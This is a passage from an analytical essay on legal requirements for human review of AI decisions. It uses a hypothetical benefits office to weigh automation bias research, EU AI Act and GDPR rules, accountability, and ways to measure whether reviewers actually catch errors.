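Another approach is to give the reviewer the whole task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tried this in a flight simulation. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system handled the engine task. They also had to notice when the system failed. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back.

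Before that point, all the groups were poor at detecting failures. Afterwards, participants who had done the task by hand detected significantly more failures than those for whom it stayed automated throughout. A version that returned the task only to people who had been monitoring badly also worked.

It isn't clear from the experiment why this works. The participants may have become more alert, remembered what to look for, or got into the habit of looking at the engine display. They also had two other tasks to attend to, and in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who only had to monitor needed no such help. A full-time claims reviewer may therefore gain less. The benefit lasted for the rest of a 90-minute experiment, but it may not last for a week.

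Ten minutes in 90 would take a modest share of an office reviewer's time, about 53 minutes of an eight-hour day. If deciding a claim from scratch takes four minutes, she could decide about 13 claims a day without the AI, or about 650 over 50 working days. That is slightly more than the random sample of roughly 600 that the office needs anyway to show that the AI's error rate is below 0.5%. If the office draws those claims at random and compares her answers with the AI's, she stays in practice and the office can estimate the AI's error rate from the same work.

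### Shorter sessions and rotation

If attention fades over a session, the simplest remedy is to shorten the session. Under European rules, airport screeners should normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes before a break or another task.

Longer sessions may do less harm than this rule implies. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, followed screeners at an international airport for four months. Some worked for up to an hour at a time and others for 20 minutes. Those on long sessions kept a stable hit rate when the flow of bags was low or average, but when it was high, they sped up and their hit rate fell as the session went on. This is the reverse of what the underload objection predicts, which is that performance suffers when there is too little to do.

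Even where detection falls over time, shorter sessions recover only part of the loss. In the fatigue curve that Zhang and colleagues used, the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. If the fall was steady, they detected 72% on average. A break after 50 mammograms would have raised the average to 75% if the radiologists had recovered fully. A gain of that size would let the benefits reviewer catch one or two more of the 50 errors in her cases. Breaks cannot help her catch the errors she would miss even when fresh.

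Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks, an idea that has been recommended more often than tested. Unlike adding a second duty during review, rotation doesn't require reviewers to divide their attention, as participants in the flight simulations had to. A caseworker might review files until eleven and then answer the phone. However, she loses time reorienting herself after each change, and the office has to train more people to review.

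### Which designs work when errors are rare?

Only the airport study tested one of these designs in professional work where real targets are extremely rare, and it found that short sessions helped little except under heavy load. The robot experiment came fairly close to these conditions, because the machine left few defects for people to find, but it demonstrates a danger of checking behind a reliable partner without showing how to prevent it.

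The evidence for the designs that aim most directly at independent thinking is much weaker when the AI's error rate is low. The AI was wrong in 25% of cases in the meal experiment, 30% in the word puzzles and 23% in the data sets that Berger and colleagues recombined. In the heart-sound study it was wrong in at least 10%. None of these experiments can show whether people would keep forming their own judgement for months if it matched the AI's 99 times in 100, or would start entering the most likely answer instead.

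An office could test this with little extra work by hiding the AI's answer on ten of each day's 200 files, chosen at random. The reviewer would decide those ten from scratch, and the office would track how often she disagrees with the AI and which of them turns out to be right. If most of the disagreements are her mistakes, hiding the answer on all 200 would add both work and wrong decisions.

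## Should the law keep requiring human review?

There are good reasons for the law to keep people involved in AI decisions, but few of them require someone to read every decision a highly reliable system makes. Reading every decision helps most when nobody has tested the AI properly, and even then testing usually helps more. Claimants also want someone who will listen to them and give reasons, which a reviewer with 2.4 minutes per file can hardly do. A better law would require offices to show that their reviewers catch errors. It would also need to specify when an AI may decide high-confidence cases alone, because the GDPR treats those as solely automated decisions.

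### Is the AI as reliable as its provider claims?

Defenders of the duty can first question the objection's second premise, that wrong decisions are rare. An office may have only the vendor's test score, and even an error rate it measured itself is an average. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 claimants are self-employed, and the AI gets 40 of their claims wrong but only ten of the other 9,600. Its overall error rate is still 0.5%, but it wrongly decides the claims of one in ten self-employed people. If the law let the office drop its reviewer because the overall rate is low, those claimants would lose the only person who might notice the errors.

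However, a reviewer who reads every file is badly placed to notice a high error rate among self-employed claims. She sees about eight of them a day among 192 others, and on average fewer than one of the eight is wrong. If someone decided 100 self-employed claims from scratch, at four minutes each, the office would find about ten errors in less than a day. It could then pass all 400 self-employed claims to a person. This works only if the office thinks of testing that group separately, and an attentive reviewer might spot a pattern nobody had thought to look for.

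An AI can also become less reliable. If the housing allowance changes and the AI starts to get 3% of claims wrong, a reviewer who reads 1,000 files a week will encounter about 30 errors. Even if she catches only a tenth of them, she will find three a week, whereas a weekly sample of 25 claims contains fewer than one on average. So poor review can reveal the problem sooner than a small sample. But the review takes 40 hours and the sample less than two. In 40 hours she could decide 600 claims from scratch, including about 18 that the AI now gets wrong. With either method, she has to know about the new allowance herself to recognize the errors.

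Doubts about an AI's reliability support a duty to keep testing it. Human review of every case makes sense until an office has tested its AI.

### What else is review for?

Some purposes of review have little to do with error rates. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) asks whether lawmakers should judge human involvement by the quality of decisions or by something else. Green discusses several such purposes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. People expect officials to respond to their individual circumstances, and many find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. People affected by automated decisions often get no notice and no real chance to challenge them.

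Human review might serve a claimant's dignity, give her a hearing, provide reasons, or make somebody accountable. Nominal review does almost none of this. If the reviewer approves a refusal without reading it, nobody has considered the claimant's circumstances or listened to her. The reviewer can't explain an unread decision, so any reasons in the refusal letter come from the AI. The claimant gets an official's name, but that official can't account for the decision.

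An attentive reviewer does better, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. She reads the file but doesn't meet the claimant, and she has no time to phone. If she agrees with the AI, she may write nothing. Her review might satisfy a claimant who only wants a human to have looked at the case, but it doesn't give the claimant a chance to respond to a point the AI got wrong.

Some people believe that only a person may refuse another person help, however accurate the machine is. Neither error rates nor the underload objection can refute this view. But people who hold it should object more strongly than most to review in name only, and should probably want caseworkers to make the refusals themselves rather than check the AI's. Verfassungsblog warns against the trust in people behind this view, since people may seem safer than machines only because their flaws are familiar. That trust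 could entrench bad practices and lead lawmakers to overlook improvements that well-designed automation offers.

### Would review on request serve people better?

The EU already relies on human review after a complaint for content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms can remove posts automatically, but Article 20 requires them to involve appropriately qualified staff when a user complains.

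Review on request would free a lot of time at the benefits office. Reading 10,000 files at 2.4 minutes each takes 400 hours. If 300 claimants ask for a review, the same 400 hours allow 80 minutes for each of them. The reviewer can phone the claimant, ask for a missing payslip and write an explanation. Review on request therefore gives claimants a much better hearing and much better reasons than a quick look at every file.

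Reviewing decisions only after someone complains has two serious drawbacks. First, a claimant may have missed her rent by the time anyone reads her complaint. Verfassungsblog raises the same doubt about platforms, where later review may not repair the harm done by an automated removal. Second, many people never complain, because they are ill, struggle with the language of the letter, or don't realise the decision was wrong.

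The office can reduce both problems by contacting people before it refuses their claims. If it spent the 400 hours on the 1,500 refusals in the earlier example, each would get 16 minutes, enough for a short phone call. Claimants could then object before they lost any money, and nobody would have to know how to start an appeal. This would not help people the AI awarded too little. For them, the office would still need random samples and an easy way to complain.

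### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer can make it easier to blame someone without making the right person accountable. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the reviewer's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had not correctly identified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while the software was driving. The driver also failed to brake in time, but other people had made the decisions that left her as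 the last safeguard.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

A benefits reviewer could end up in the same position. In the bell-curve model, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who uses the most accurate criterion still misses 47 or 48 of the 50 errors. Her signature would be on all the errors she missed, and a newspaper could truthfully report that a caseworker had approved them.

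Elish's argument is limited because it concerns how the public perceives blame, not who is legally liable, and she supports it with only a few famous accidents. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer when the story became public.

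Supporters of mandatory review can reply that the law should protect reviewers rather than abolish their job. The law could make the office answer for every decision, whoever signed it, and hold a reviewer responsible only if she failed to do something she realistically could have done. That would be a sensible addition to the review requirement, but it weakens the claim that review provides accountability, since the office would have to answer for its decisions even without a reviewer.

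### Justifying the system first

Green's broader objection is that rules requiring a human to check each decision make it acceptable for governments to use algorithms they shouldn't be using. Legislators worry that a tool is inaccurate or too rigid, so they require an official to review its decisions, and the agency then adopts the tool without fixing either problem. Vendors and agencies can also shift responsibility onto the official.

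He proposes "institutional oversight," which has two stages. First, an agency must explain in writing why it is appropriate to use the algorithm. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or is badly suited to the decision, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on a reviewer, it must also cite evidence that this kind of review works. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the justification is approved through democratic review.

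Green's scheme allows mainly algorithmic decisions where the algorithm is highly trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, though he does not want governments simply to drop human review. Some of the benefits office's work would fit, such as working out an allowance from payslips. Deciding whether a bereavement excuses a late application takes a good deal more discretion. The office could therefore let the AI calculate allowances and have caseworkers judge the reasons for late applications, even where the AI is confident.

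Green's proposal suits a reliable AI better than a blanket review duty does, because it requires the agency to address reliability first. But the written justification could become a formality too. An agency that wants the software has good reason to describe the evidence generously, and the approving body may lack the time or expertise to object. Approval also happens before the AI handles real claims, so it can't replace later checks. The proposal does at least give the decision to people who can reject the whole system, which no caseworker can do.

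### Human monitors only where tests show they work

A 2023 policy brief, *Human oversight done right*, proposed changes to the draft AI Act. It recommended that Article 14 acknowledge how often people struggle to judge an algorithm's recommendations. It also called for empirical tests of human oversight in every high-risk application, and for feedback to decision-makers on their past decisions.

An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine presents similar ideas and is more specific about the tests. It suggests including randomised trials in the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before going on the market. If the system shows biases that human oversight cannot prevent, the article argues, it should not be used in that form. The article accepts that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

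A failed test could call for opposite responses, though, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong once in five decisions and reviewers don't catch its errors, the office should stop using it. If it is wrong once in 200 and reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the office might do better to drop the reviewers. So a law that required such tests would also need to set how accurate an AI must be to work without reviewers.

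Randomised trials also take a lot of work when errors are rare. Suppose the office randomly assigns claims either to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer who cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the office needs about 9,400 claims in each group, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each claim.

The office can find out whether its reviewer helps by rechecking the decisions she changed, without running a trial. A trial is more useful for comparing ways to organise the review.

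The brief's proposal for feedback also needs care, because a benefits reviewer who learned every evening that nearly all the AI's decisions had been right might become more reluctant to object, as people given feedback did in the visual search experiments. Feedback on planted errors should have less of this effect.

### Can the law require people to be aware of their bias?

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains why regulators would find it hard to enforce the AI Act's requirement that providers help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to the paper, this seems to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly.

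Awareness is an inner state, so an inspector can't observe it directly. Courts do establish some inner states, such as criminal intent, but it is less clear what would prove that a reviewer had forgotten about automation bias. A provider may therefore treat the duty to create awareness as a requirement to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading, arguing that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and that if the bias occurs, that could be evidence that the provider failed to create awareness.

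But it is also hard to prove that the bias occurred. A reviewer who approves one wrong refusal may have trusted the AI too much, or she may have made the same mistake alone. To tell the difference, researchers need many decisions and usually an experiment. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a crossover study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Each clinician worked both with and without the AI, which gave the researchers a comparison that a court looking at a single refusal does not have.

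Sometimes people can't agree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from research on fairness in hiring. A provider promises that its AI will select each group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own measure. An overseer who approves it may be biased towards the AI, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one person means little.

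The duty also falls only on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the working environment and much of the training, which also affect the bias. The Act's rules for deployers never mention the bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think one can plausibly read such a duty into Article 26's rules on competence, training and support.

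A duty that names only one bias might also lead providers to overcorrect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers could encourage overseers to reject too much of the AI's output, since the Act seems to put less emphasis on that mistake. This would harm the deployer and the people affected. With a reliable AI, the harm could be large, because needless changes can easily outnumber the AI's errors.

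For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to depend on expert witnesses, who could study the reviewers' working conditions or look for suspicious time stamps. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The most rigorous standard would require testing each oversight arrangement, though they doubt that lawmakers will accept the cost. A cheaper option is a list of known causes and remedies that psychologists have checked.

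### A checklist or an experiment?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares these two approaches for Article 14 as a whole. An auditor using a checklist confirms, for example, that the overseer has received training and a warning about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an office can pass even if its reviewer misses every error.

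In an experiment, overseers monitor the AI for a set period, and the testers count how many bad outputs the overseers detect and correctly override. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not carry over to another office. The testers must also decide whether to repeat the experiment after each software update or change of staff. The paper suggests combining the checklist with experiments, by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

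According to the paper, almost any arrangement could count as compliant without a concrete standard, because an office can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. Small firms without a compliance department might avoid AI altogether because they couldn't tell what the law required.

How long reviewers have used a system before they are tested also matters. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure. A reviewer who does well in her first week, when she is curious about the software, may do much worse in her sixth month.

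### What should an inspector measure?

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewer changes. If she corrects a share h of the AI's errors and wrongly changes a share f of its right decisions, her override rate is

e × h + (1 − e) × f

An inspector who knows only the result can't work out the three quantities behind it. The table shows three offices where the reviewer changes 50 of 10,000 decisions.

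| | Errors by the AI | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, idle reviewer | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Good AI, reviewer who guesses | 50 | almost none | about 50 | about 100 |

All three offices have an override rate of 0.5%. The first has the best possible result, and the second's review is nominal. A regulator who distrusts low override rates would suspect both equally. If she demanded a rate of at least 2%, the first office would have to change 200 decisions, and at least 150 of those changes would make a right decision wrong.

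Time per case is more informative, but mainly when it is too short for anyone to have read the file, as with refusals signed every two seconds. A review time of two and a half minutes is much weaker evidence.

Planting errors among the decisions comes closest to measuring how many real errors a reviewer catches. Suppose the law requires a reviewer to catch more than half of the errors. If the office plants 20, she must catch at least 15 for an inspector to be 95% confident that her true rate is above half. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average passes this test about four times in five, but one who catches 60% passes only about once in eight. With 100 planted errors, the pass mark is 59. The 80% reviewer then passes almost every time, and the 60% reviewer passes about three times in five.

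The office should spread the planted errors out, since people search differently when errors are common. At four per working day, planting 100 errors takes five weeks. Planting them all in one afternoon would measure how well the reviewer performs during an inspection rather than in ordinary work.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | That the reviewer changes some decisions | Whether the changes are right, or how many errors she misses |
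| Time per case | That she had too little time to read the file | That she took in what she read |
| Planted errors | The share of such errors she catches | Whether she catches other kinds, or spoils right decisions |
| Recheck of changed decisions | Whether her changes do more good than harm | How many errors she misses |

The last two measures complement each other. A reviewer who reverses every decision catches all the planted errors but fails the recheck, while one who makes a single correct change a year passes the recheck but misses the planted errors. A better duty could require both measures, plus a random sample to estimate the AI's own error rate. This would fit the word "effectively" in Article 14 better than a duty to be aware of a bias. Because it would cost more than a checklist, lawmakers might reasonably limit it to decisions that can do serious harm.

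### Is it legal to let the AI decide its confident cases?

Selective deferral seems compatible with the main part of Article 14, which requires that someone be able to override any of the AI's decisions, not that they read them all. In the earlier example, the AI decides 9,500 claims and passes 500 to the reviewer, of which 8% are wrong. The provider could argue that this makes oversight more effective, since the reviewer sees errors often enough to expect them.

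But that reviewer cannot affect the ten errors among the 9,500 confident decisions, and Article 14 is meant to reduce that kind of remaining risk. The office would therefore need someone else to sample the confident decisions, with the power to reverse any of them and to stop the system. Software that sent out refusals nobody could reopen would hardly meet the Act's requirement. How much sampling is enough remains open until the Commission or a court says more. Where the two-person rule for facial matches applies, the AI may not decide alone, however confident it is.

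The GDPR is the greater obstacle. No human takes part in the 9,500 confident decisions, and each one determines whether someone receives money from the state. They are almost certainly solely automated decisions under Article 22, so the office needs one of the three exceptions. It has no contract with the claimants, and consent is a poor basis because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse. The remaining exception is a national law that authorises automation and contains safeguards. According to Verfassungsblog, those safeguards must include a right to human intervention.

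Without such a law, the office has to give a person real influence over all 10,000 decisions. Article 22 thus stops the office from openly letting the AI decide the easy cases, but pushes it towards having people review every case, which is when review is most likely to become nominal.

Compliance with the AI Act doesn't solve this. In 2021 the EU's data protection bodies said qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, because in SCHUFA the court considered how strongly the automated result determined the final decision, not the person's formal powers. An office could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, and still be making automated decisions.

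The same reasoning could apply to the 500 claims that the AI passes to the reviewer. If she sees the AI's answer and almost always follows it, a court might treat those decisions as automated too. The office could avoid this by hiding the answer and letting her decide from scratch. Fact-checkers in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues lost little or no accuracy when they worked this way.

As a compromise, the AI could grant claims alone while a person decides every refusal, however confident the AI is. The people with the most to lose would then always have a human decision-maker. The office would still need a legal ground for the grants, since Article 22 covers any decision with legal effects, including welcome ones. Some of the grants would also be too low.

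A national law that authorised deferral could set conditions that the AI Act leaves open. Such a law might require the office to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the AI's confident decisions are wrong. The office could meet that standard by having people decide about 1,260 of those claims afresh and finding no more than two errors. An AI that gets ten in 9,500 wrong would pass this test about 85% of the time. At four minutes a claim, the test would take ten and a half working days. The deferred claims would take another two and a half, making 13 days in total, compared with 50 for reading every claim. The law could require the office to spend some of the other 37 days on people who ask for a review.
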